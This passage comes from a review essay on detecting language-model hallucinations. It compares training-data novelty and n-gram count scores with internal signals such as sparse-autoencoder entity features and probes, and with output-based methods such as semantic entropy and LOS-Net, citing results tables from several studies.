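2. Reranking. They cut the output into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens. A more precise model compares each piece with the retrieved text, token by token, and they keep the highest similarity.
3. Calibration. They divide that similarity by the median for human-written text of the same kind and length.

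Similarity scores need calibration because even human text that is certainly absent from the corpus scores well above zero, and these scores vary with length and subject. A high calibrated score means low novelty. For example, if a passage has a raw score of 0.6 and the human median is 0.5, dividing the first by the second gives a calibrated score of 1.2, so the passage is more similar to the corpus than new human writing typically is.

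Davydov and colleagues applied the method to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. When the models continued a human-written document, SmolLM's text was about as novel as the human continuation, and SmolLM2's was slightly less novel. Without a document to continue, both families produced text closer to their training data.

The paper warns that the measure might confuse creativity with hallucination, because nonsense is also far from anything in the corpus. Its main comparison therefore includes only answers that passed a correctness test. These came from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a rewriting benchmark. Correct mathematics answers tended to be close to the corpus, because there are few ways to write out a short calculation, while correct TruthfulQA answers were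 more novel. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made correct answers more novel, most clearly in SmolLM2.

This shows that correct answers can be novel, but not whether novel answers are more or less likely to be correct, because the comparison left out the wrong ones. The counts of correct answers add a little evidence, but greater novelty went with better performance in one comparison and worse performance in another. Instruction tuning raised the larger SmolLM2's correct GSM8K answers from 394 to 649 while making them more novel. The smaller SmolLM2 models were also more novel than the larger ones, yet they got only 40 right before instruction tuning and 117 after it.

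Some of the added novelty may also come from the choice of corpus. Davydov and colleagues searched the pretraining data, not the instruction-tuning examples. When the tuned SmolLM2 was asked how many people were in its family, it replied that as an AI it had no personal experiences, and this answer scored 0.52. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that instruction tuning explicitly teaches such replies, so this one, though new relative to the pretraining data, was probably not new relative to everything the model had trained on.

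### The swallowed-gum example

Davydov and colleagues illustrate the effect of instruction tuning with two answers to a TruthfulQA question about what happens if you swallow gum. The reference answer is that it passes through your digestive system. Before tuning, the larger SmolLM2 answered that swallowing gum is not harmful, which scored 4.88, far more familiar than the reference. After tuning, it answered that gum can block the digestive system and that it is best not to swallow it, which scored 0.51.

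The paper counts both answers as correct and describes the novel one as offering additional detail, but only the familiar answer agrees with the reference. The novel answer's warning isn't strictly false, since a blockage is possible in rare cases, but the answer leaves out what normally happens and would probably mislead a reader. An overseer would want only the novel answer flagged, and a novelty detector would do that. The example therefore supports the opposing view better than the one it is meant to illustrate. It also suggests that the correctness test passed some doubtful answers, though one case can't show how many.

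Another pair of answers suggests that the score is unreliable for single outputs. A GSM8K problem asks how long a car travelling at half of 60 miles per hour takes to cover 480 miles. Both versions of the model divided 60 by 2, then 480 by 30, and gave 16 hours in almost the same words. The answers scored 1.31 and 0.73, on opposite sides of the human baseline. Davydov and colleagues intend the scores for comparing whole sets of outputs. When they used a different set of human answers as the baseline, their main conclusions held, but the order of the two tuned SmolLM2 models reversed.

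### Why absence counts against a fact but not a derivation

A model that has learned how to calculate a slope can do so even if no training document contains that particular calculation, but it can learn a person's birthday only from training data that reveals the date. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this difference in two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

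They used influence functions, which estimate how much the log-probability of an answer would change if a given document had not been in the training data. Covering the full corpus would have taken far too much compute, so they sampled five million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens. For each model, they ranked these documents by influence on 40 factual answers and 40 answers to simple mathematics problems.

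For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematics problems. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents, so the mathematical answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

The influential documents often showed a method instead. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem tended to influence the answers to slope problems with different numbers too. For each of the 20 slope problems, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model's answer included code or mathematics explaining how to calculate a slope.

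The main weakness is that the sample may have missed rare documents that the models rely on, which Ruis and colleagues acknowledge but consider unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also chose types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so the results may not apply to harder reasoning. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) later tested the role of procedures by training models directly on data generated by explicit algorithms. This training improved particular reasoning skills, and which skills improved depended on the type of data.

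Finding no match for a claim in the training data is better evidence of error for some claims than for others. Suppose a model has to find the slope of the line through (3, 17) and (11, 73). The answer is 56/8, or 7. The training data probably contains no statement about this line, so a novelty detector would flag both the correct answer and a wrong one such as 8. Recalculating the slope takes seconds and shows which answer is correct.

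### Two new results in mathematics

In 2026, AI models produced correct results that contradicted what their training data would have suggested. One result concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős showed that a square grid gives somewhat more than n such pairs, and conjectured that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for a fixed ε above zero.

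In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter proof, which they verified themselves, and trace the ideas behind it. In their version ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value refutes the conjecture. The proof uses towers of number fields (number systems that extend the fractions), which other mathematicians had already built for other purposes. Erdős's grid corresponds to a single fixed field, and the new step was to let the fields grow without limit.

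Most of the components therefore had precedents, but the conclusion was new. Alon and colleagues write that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, so a corpus search would probably have found more support for the false conjecture than for its negation. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, later found the same central approach, which suggests that existing mathematics was enough to reach it.

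The proof established the result. Besides the human verification, *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This version takes two earlier theorems as given, and the researchers compared both with the original publications. A separate Lean version relies on the same two theorems.

The other result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, which is about maps that use polynomials to turn one point's coordinates into another's. If the map's Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, it is possible to reverse the map within a small region around any point. The conjecture was that a polynomial map must then reverse it everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions:

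F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check part of this by hand. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls verifying the counterexample extremely quick, but notes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map, since more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle almost immediately, without needing to know where it came from. Van den Essen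 (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, writes that after working on the problem since 1985, he could not at first see how anyone had found the map.

Familiarity would have been a poor guide to correctness here. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample existed and that the problem remained open. This false answer agreed with decades of writing about the conjecture.

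Where a result came from still matters for credit. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, 16 mathematicians responded to the Erdős result with a declaration that asks researchers to disclose their use of AI and properly credit earlier work. A corpus search could help find that earlier work, though it can't show whether a proof is valid.

Two famous successes do not show how often a model's new mathematical claims are correct, because failed attempts rarely get attention. Mathematics also has unusually conclusive ways to check a claim, while a new statement about history or medicine could be just as true but much harder to confirm.

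### The reply that the flag was meant for facts

A supporter of the novelty flag can accept all these examples, because the flag was meant for factual claims. Kalai and Vempala's hallucination bound covers only arbitrary facts. They suggest that mistakes about systematic facts may not be hallucinations, since people often call them errors of reasoning or arithmetic. QuCo-RAG similarly looks for pairs of named entities, and a slope calculation contains none.

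This is a good reply, but it requires someone to sort the claims before checking them, and a single text often mixes both kinds. The proof by Alon and colleagues uses an upper bound from number theory and cites a page of an earlier work for it, which they found with ChatGPT's help. Checking whether the bound is true requires mathematics, but checking whether the page contains it requires looking at the record, and a corpus search might catch an invented reference.

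Some factual claims can be derived from others. If one document gives a politician's date of birth and another gives the date of an election, a model can correctly state her age on election day even if no document does. Similarly, a corpus might link the film *Polish-Russian War* to its director, Xawery Żuławski, and Żuławski to his mother, Małgorzata Braunek, without ever mentioning the film and Braunek together. A true statement that Braunek is the mother of the film's director could then have a co-occurrence count of zero if it doesn't name him. Checking each link separately would avoid wrongly flagging the statement, but only if the model names the director or the checker can work out who he is.

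## The case for reading familiarity from the model itself

An overseer usually wants to know what a model learned, but a corpus search shows only what it could have learned. A large model will usually retain more about a name than a small model trained on the same corpus, even though the name's count is the same for both. Later training can also add knowledge that a search of the pretraining data misses, as with SmolLM2's reply that it is an AI without personal experiences. Researchers who take this third view look for familiarity in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, or in its output probabilities. This avoids searching trillions of tokens, although outsiders can rarely see a proprietary model's activations.

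### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. It tested what each model could say about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The labels therefore reflect what the model could recall rather than how often the name occurs in its training data.

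At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild x from a few directions out of a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Researchers call each direction d a feature. Its coefficient a is how active it is, and most coefficients are zero for any one token. For each of the four entity types, Ferrando and colleagues scored every feature by how often it was active on known entities minus how often it was active on unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They then picked the features whose lowest score across the four types was highest.

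The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles and the known-entity features less often, so both respond to names that are new relative to the training data.

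To test whether the features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of one feature's direction to the model's activations while it read 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of them. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals and could make the model invent details about a nonexistent player. The added vectors were about twice as large as the activations, so these results don't show what the features do at normal strength. In a better test, they removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

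The features also influence recall. Attention heads move information between tokens, and in Gemma 2 2B some of them carry a subject's attributes to the position where the model produces its answer. Adding the unknown-entity direction made these heads attend less to the subject's name, even for known entities.

### A default refusal that recognition suppresses

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is on by default makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a known-entity feature suppresses this circuit and the model answers. The unknown name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the feature, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated "known answer" features,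 the model replied fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

The same mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse instead. A co-occurrence check would probably have missed this error too, since many documents about deep learning likely mention both Karpathy and that famous paper.

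Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The default-refusal explanation is therefore partial. It is also based on a few examples, and the study doesn't measure how often such misfires cause hallucinations.

### Recognizing a name and knowing the facts

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the gap between familiarity and accuracy in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study asked each model who or what each name referred to, and recorded the activations before the model wrote anything. It used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four groups: athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

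One of its measures, the inverse participation ratio, describes how concentrated the activity is. Each neuron's share of the activity is its squared activation divided by the sum of all the squared activations, and the ratio is the sum of the squared shares. If one of four neurons has all the activity, the ratio is 1. If all four are equally active, it is 4 × (1/4)², or 0.25. The idea was that recalling a known subject would involve a more concentrated pattern than guessing.

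For athletes, the better of two such measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98, depending on the model. It separated famous athletes from obscure real ones about as well, so it was not just detecting odd-looking names. Even the smallest model had this signal, but under the more lenient of two grading schemes, it gave five correct answers out of five for only 6 of the 42 famous athletes, compared with 33 for the largest model.

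Telling right from wrong answers about the famous athletes was much harder. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, scored from 0.58 to 0.93 in the comparisons with enough right and wrong answers. With so few athletes and so many layers, scores above 0.7 can arise by chance, and Brzezinka treats even the 0.93 as suggestive. The models also made little use of the familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, they refused twice and hedged once.

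Signals that track errors more directly have had mixed results. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that distinguished correct from incorrect answers in a chat model with an AUROC of 0.73. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can reliably predict hallucinations. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons are predictive, but found none that worked across all three of its question sets. By contrast, Brzezinka's familiarity probes usually worked well on entity types they had not been trained on.

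### Log-probability and semantic entropy

Output probabilities are easier to obtain than activations. In the simplest method, an overseer flags an answer if the average log-probability of its tokens is low, or if any single token has a low log-probability. However, even when a model puts nearly all its probability on one date, it may split that probability between the wordings "in 1962" and "during 1962".

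Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2024, was designed to remove this problem. It works in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness.
2. Another model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. The entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers, or of probability, in each group.

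Suppose a model gives five answers about the target of sotorasib. If all five mean KRAS G12C, however they are worded, the entropy is 0. If four mean G12C and one means G12D, it is about 0.50, and if all five disagree, it is about 1.61. Entropy is well suited to facts that a model never learned, because its guesses tend to differ. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which would have produced the highest possible entropy for three answers. If it had repeated one wrong date, the entropy would have been 0.

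Semantic entropy is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. It requires several answers to each question, and later researchers have trained probes to estimate it from a single set of activations. In Brzezinka's study, semantic entropy scored 0.87 at separating correct answers from hallucinations across all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones. This is higher than the scores for the activation measures, but some of it probably comes from separating familiar names from unfamiliar ones, so it is not directly comparable with the results for famous athletes alone.

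### Learning from the full output distribution

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, point out that the chosen token's probability leaves out a lot of information. A token with a probability of 0.5 might have one rival, also at 0.5, or 50 rivals at 0.01 each. Their method, LOS-Net, uses the 1,000 highest probabilities at each position, along with the probability and rank of the actual token. A small transformer with about a million parameters learns from labeled examples to turn these numbers into a score. Scoring a text takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second.

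The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers. HotpotQA is one of the benchmarks Min and colleagues used to test QuCo-RAG, Movies consists of questions about film roles, and the IMDB task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The fourth column is for classifiers that train on the same labels but use only the probability and rank of the chosen tokens.

| Model and task | Best simple probability score | Semantic entropy | Classifier, chosen tokens only | LOS-Net | Probe on activations |
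|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B, Movies | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B, IMDB | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B, Movies | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, IMDB | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

LOS-Net beat every method that uses only outputs. On the two factual tasks, its lead over the best untrained method was 0.02 to 0.06. The large gains were on IMDB, where an error is a misjudged review rather than a fabricated fact. Most of the IMDB gain also appeared in classifiers given only the chosen tokens, so it came mainly from training on labeled examples of the task.

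The same design can also perform membership inference, or "data contamination detection" in the paper's terms. On book excerpts, LOS-Net scored 0.89 to 0.96 across four models. The best existing methods that don't need a second model for comparison scored 0.69 to 0.90.

### One signal or one flexible classifier

LOS-Net's success on both tasks gives little support to the idea that a single familiarity signal reveals both what a model trained on and when it is fabricating, because Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each task. The contamination classifier used the probabilities the model assigned to a text it was given, while the hallucination classifier used those it assigned to its own answer. They also proved that LOS-Net can approximate a broad family of scoring rules, including the standard ones for each task, which explains how one design can work for both even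 if the useful patterns have nothing in common.

The two versions also generalized differently. A contamination detector trained on one model usually worked on another without further training, and in 10 of 12 such tests it beat the other methods that need no comparison model. Without further training, hallucination detectors did not outperform simple probability scores. After some additional training on the new model or dataset, they usually did better than detectors trained from scratch. Part of what they had learned was therefore reusable, but this only shows a shared pattern among hallucination tasks. To show that contamination and hallucination detection share a signal, researchers would need to train a classifier on one task and test it on the other.

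There is also reason to expect the signals to differ, because a model may have trained on a false statement many times. A good contamination detector should score that statement as familiar, but a good hallucination detector should flag it.

### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal signals mostly show whether a model is drawing on knowledge about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. A model might draw on such knowledge and still be wrong, for example by stating that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training data links him so strongly to that city.

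The researchers put 12,293 questions to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each asking for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of a person in Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, meaning that it relied on what the model had learned about the person. They called the other errors unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

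They then tested how well various signals separate each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC results for Llama:

| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
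| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All six signals worked well on unassociated hallucinations and poorly on associated ones. Page views, a rough stand-in for how often a person appears in the training data, show the same pattern. Reading familiarity from the model therefore doesn't fix the main weakness of QuCo-RAG's co-occurrence check, which is that it misses wrong relations between entities that appear together in the corpus.

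The way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors sharpens the contrast. By definition, an associated hallucination depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, which helps explain why signals of this dependence fail to flag it. These hallucinations made up only 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% among the most popular people. The share in practice may be closer to 29%, since users probably ask about well-known people more often. The questions were short and covered just four relations, so the shares could be quite different in longer answers.

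Training the model to refuse had the same limitation. After training on unassociated hallucinations, Llama refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It refused questions it had previously answered correctly at about the same rate, 29.5%.

### Confident errors about things the model knows

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) describe errors that would be hard to catch even with a perfect measure of memory. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in one standard attempt and five randomized ones. They then placed each question in a slightly different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project or two students taking a test that they only need to pass. Some of the model's answers became wrong.

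The researchers chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but 10% to 40% of the errors were above it, whether they measured certainty by token probability, the gap between the two most likely tokens, or semantic entropy. In the child setting, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about the same share of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Training a model as an assistant may therefore make its probabilities a worse guide to errors.

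These confident errors recurred across the two settings more often than chance would predict. For base Mistral on one set of questions, the settings shared 28% of them, compared with 5% for random selections of errors of the same size. But Simhi and colleagues chose the settings to provoke mistakes, and one setting contained deliberate misspellings, so the experiment doesn't show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

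In these cases, a familiarity signal could correctly show that the model knows the subject, and even that it has stored the right answer, when the answer it gives is wrong. Measuring memory more accurately would not help, so an overseer would need a signal that depends on the particular answer, or a check against an outside source.

### Whether later work answers these objections

*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) argues for looking at internal signals because output probabilities can fail to distinguish confident errors from reliable knowledge. Internal signals would help if a confident error left a trace inside the model that doesn't reach its output. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked for such a trace by comparing correct and incorrect answers that models had given a probability of at least 95%. It used the logit lens,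 a method that converts the activations at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. Predictions for right and wrong answers developed in much the same way, settling only in the late layers, and gave no early warning of an error. However, a probe trained to detect errors might find information that the logit lens does not reveal.

*D-Score* (2026) responds with a narrower claim, that its signal should detect unsupported statements only when the model's own internal information makes them doubtful. This is reasonable, but it leaves out cases where the model has learned something false or follows a misleading association with no internal sign of conflict.

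The most favorable recent evidence comes from *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which compares detectors by where they measure uncertainty. Internal signals were the best at detecting what the paper classes as confabulations. Signals in the answer's wording were the worst, because a confabulated answer contains no verbal hint of doubt. But uncertainty-based methods as a group were best at flagging answers that already expressed uncertainty, and in one setting they missed half of the confabulations. Methods that used no uncertainty signal reduced confabulation more, because these include the ones that consult outside knowledge.

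It is also unclear how much activations add to what the output already shows. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that a probe's high score doesn't settle this, and that the probe should be compared with several output signals combined. In Bar-Shalom and colleagues' results, the activation probe clearly beat LOS-Net in only one of six comparisons, and it did much worse on Llama's IMDB answers. For many purposes, an overseer who has the full output probabilities may therefore lose little by not having the activations.

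## How well training-data counts separate true answers from false ones

Output probabilities are very easy to collect, so a corpus search is worthwhile only if it reveals errors they miss. The most direct test is *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, in which Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on RedPajama-INCITE, a pair of open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They built a suffix array over 1.3 trillion tokens of the models' training data, leaving out only a small set of books.

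The models answered questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and CoQA. The first two contain open questions that a model has to answer from memory. In CoQA, the model reads a passage and usually answers with a few words copied from it. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it did not exactly match a reference answer, then repeated the analysis with a looser rule that required only enough overlap in wording. Both rules compare wording, so they can mark a correct answer as false if it is written in an unexpected form.

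### Two ways to turn counts into a score

The simpler score is an average count:

S_raw(z) = (1/|G|) × Σ count(g)

Here z is a question or an answer, G is the set of its n-grams for some fixed n, |G| is the size of that set, and the sum runs over every n-gram g in G. Zhang and colleagues list five 3-grams from a question about who wrote the Communist Manifesto. "21, 1848" occurs about 4,600 times in the corpus, "for the Communist" about 56,000 times, and "Manifesto", which the tokenizer splits into three tokens, about 1.6 million times. The average over the five is about 344,000, and "Manifesto" accounts for 94% of the total. The score is a poor measure of novelty because a rare or missing phrase hardly changes it.

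The other score resembles a model's log-probability, but with the probabilities taken from corpus counts:

S_ng(z) = average of ln[(count(g) + ε) / (count(g′) + ε)]

The average is over all n-grams g in z, g′ is g without its last token, and ε = 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero. If g′ occurs 1,000 times and g occurs 500 times, the term is ln 0.5, or about −0.7. If g instead never occurs, the term is about −25, so a missing phrase does affect this score.

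However, if g′ is missing too, the fraction is ε/ε, or 1, and its logarithm is 0, the highest value a term can have. As written, the formula therefore treats wording that is completely absent from the corpus as perfectly predictable. Longer n-grams are more often missing, so this may partly explain why 5-grams worked less well than 3-grams and 4-grams. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sparse data.

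### What the counts predicted

The log-probability of the answer had a higher AUROC than any training-data count. Counts for the question's wording reached an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where questions with more common wording were answered correctly more often. On CoQA, these counts showed no measurable relation to correctness. On TriviaQA, the 3-gram scores of correctly and incorrectly answered questions differed significantly (p = 0.00003), but the two distributions overlapped heavily.

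An AUROC of 0.6 is compatible with the clear rise in accuracy with frequency that Kandpal and colleagues found, because a clear trend in averages can be a weak guide to single answers. Suppose a model correctly answers 12% of 500 questions about rare subjects and 26% of 500 questions about common ones, which is close to the gap that Min and colleagues found for OLMo-2-7B. Common subjects would then account for 68% of the correct answers, but also 46% of the wrong ones. Flagging answers by the rarity of their subject would have an AUROC of only 0.61, even though accuracy more than doubles from rare subjects to common ones.

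The counts for the answers themselves followed what Zhang and colleagues call an S-shaped trend. Up to a certain frequency, answers that were more common in the corpus were more often correct, probably because they named real people, places and things. Above that frequency, answers were often wrong, because many were stock phrases or repeated patterns that the model produced instead of an answer.

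With this shape, the AUROC can understate how well counts separate true answers from false ones. Suppose six answers occur 1, 10, 1,000, 10,000, 1 million and 10 million times in the corpus, and only the middle two are correct. Each correct answer has a higher count than two of the false ones and a lower count than the other two, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A rule that flagged the two rarest and the two most common answers would still catch every error. A novelty flag would catch only the rare ones and miss the other half.

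*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) proposes a more general reason why frequent answers could also be wrong. When a model compares two entities, such as two countries, it may favor the one that occurs more often in its training data, whichever is correct. If so, some of its wrong answers will be entities that occur more often in the training data than the correct ones.

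On CoQA, the count for the whole answer was strongly related to correctness under exact matching, but noticeably less so under the looser rule. This suggests the count partly reflected length, because a short answer is more likely than a longer one with the same meaning to occur in the corpus and to match the reference word for word.

### Adding counts to log-probability

A weak signal can still be useful if it catches errors that a stronger one misses. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers, trained classifiers on 80% of them, tested on the other 20%, and repeated this with five random seeds. One classifier was a shallow decision tree, which applies at most three yes-or-no tests to an answer's scores. The table shows its average accuracy, where guessing would give 0.5.

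| Questions, model and matching rule | Log-probability only | With average counts | With n-gram scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 7B, exact | 0.773 | 0.781 | 0.772 |
| CoQA, 7B, exact | 0.712 | 0.728 | 0.712 |
| NQ-Open, 7B, exact | 0.588 | 0.727 | 0.552 |
| TriviaQA, 7B, looser | 0.744 | 0.750 | 0.748 |
| CoQA, 7B, looser | 0.649 | 0.669 | 0.647 |
| NQ-Open, 7B, looser | 0.501 | 0.610 | 0.593 |
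| TriviaQA, 3B, looser | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.724 |
| CoQA, 3B, looser | 0.661 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| NQ-Open, 3B, looser | 0.602 | 0.551 | 0.528 |

Average counts raised accuracy by at most three points on TriviaQA and CoQA. On NQ-Open, they raised it from 0.588 to 0.727 for the 7B model under exact matching, but this larger gain is fragile for several reasons.

The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.076 without counts and 0.057 with them. The published averages are consistent with test sets of about 33 questions. If so, the gain is four or five questions per run. With the 3B model, adding counts lowered accuracy on NQ-Open.

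The tree's starting score of 0.588 was also unusually low. A single cutoff on log-probability scored 0.642 on the same questions, so the tree had probably fitted quirks of its training examples. Compared with the cutoff, the gain is about 8 points instead of 14. A small neural network scored only 0.588 even with the counts. Some of the gain may not have come from counts, because the larger set of inputs also included the log-probability of the question.

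Zhang and colleagues examined what the counts had contributed and found that one decision tree for NQ-Open used the answer's 2-gram score to isolate 57 hallucinations. The examples they give consist only of "Q:", the marker that introduced each question in the prompt. For instance, the model replied "Q:" when asked how many episodes season 6 of *Nashville* has. All these outputs had a 2-gram score of −1.42, which means that a colon follows about 24% of the occurrences of "Q" in the corpus. Their log-probabilities ranged from −0.38 to −1.29, so a cutoff on log-probability could not easily separate them from real answers.

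The counts did flag real failures here, but a one-line filter that rejects "Q:" would catch the same ones without a trillion-token index. These outputs also aren't novel, since "Q:" is extremely common. It is unclear how much they contributed to the rise to 0.727, because that figure comes from average counts, while the tree with the "Q:" group used n-gram scores. Average counts could still isolate the same outputs, since identical answers have identical counts.

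Zhang and colleagues found further evidence that counts help by training 200 trees on resampled versions of the NQ-Open data. All 200 trees produced the same verdict for 6% of test questions when they used counts, and for none when they didn't. Even with counts, the verdict on the other 94% depended on which examples the tree was trained on.

### Ordinary questions contain unseen phrases

The same study measured what share of the n-grams in each set of questions never occur in the training corpus.

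| Question set | 3-grams | 4-grams | 5-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 3% | 15% | 32% |
| NQ-Open | 5% | 21% | 44% |
| CoQA | 2% | 9% | 25% |

People wrote these questions, and most of the missing phrases are unremarkable, such as "asked king to send him". Zhang and colleagues conclude that models must often combine familiar pieces in new ways instead of recalling whole sequences. Missing phrases are therefore too common to serve as a warning by themselves.

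### What share of errors could look novel

Even a perfect search can flag only errors that are absent from the corpus. HALoGEN gives some idea of how common such errors are. Ravichander and colleagues collected about 150,000 outputs from 14 models on nine tasks and checked samples of the errors against training data. An error is Type A if the correct fact was in the data, and Type B if the data contained the wrong fact or the model took a fact out of context. The paper reserves "fabrication" for Type C errors, where neither the correct fact nor the wrong one was in the data. An error can be both Type A and Type B, as when a corpus contains both accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and false claims that he was born in Kenya.

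The searches for OLMo covered its actual training data. The training data of the Llama and GPT models is undisclosed, so the searches for those models covered open web collections instead.

| Task | Errors examined | What the search or review found |
|---|---|---|
| Python packages, OLMo | 73 names | 38% of the names occur in the corpus |
| Python packages, Llama-2 (three sizes) | 53 to 61 names per model | 43% to 51% occur |
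| Python packages, Llama-3-8B and 70B | 30 and 29 names | 60% and 72% occur |
| Python packages, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 38 and 25 names | 42% and 52% occur |
| Simplifying a text | 49 errors with a searchable term | 65% of the terms occur |
| Summarizing an article | 100 errors by the better models | 83% misread the article, 17% added an outside fact |
| Colleges of US senators | 500 cases | The correct college was commonly in the corpus |
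| Meetings between people who never overlapped | 100 errors for each of three models | The two names rarely share a document |

The package results show that a novelty flag could catch at most 62% of OLMo's false package names and 28% of Llama-3-70B's. The true maximum for the Llama and GPT models may be lower, because their full training data probably contains names that the open collections lack.

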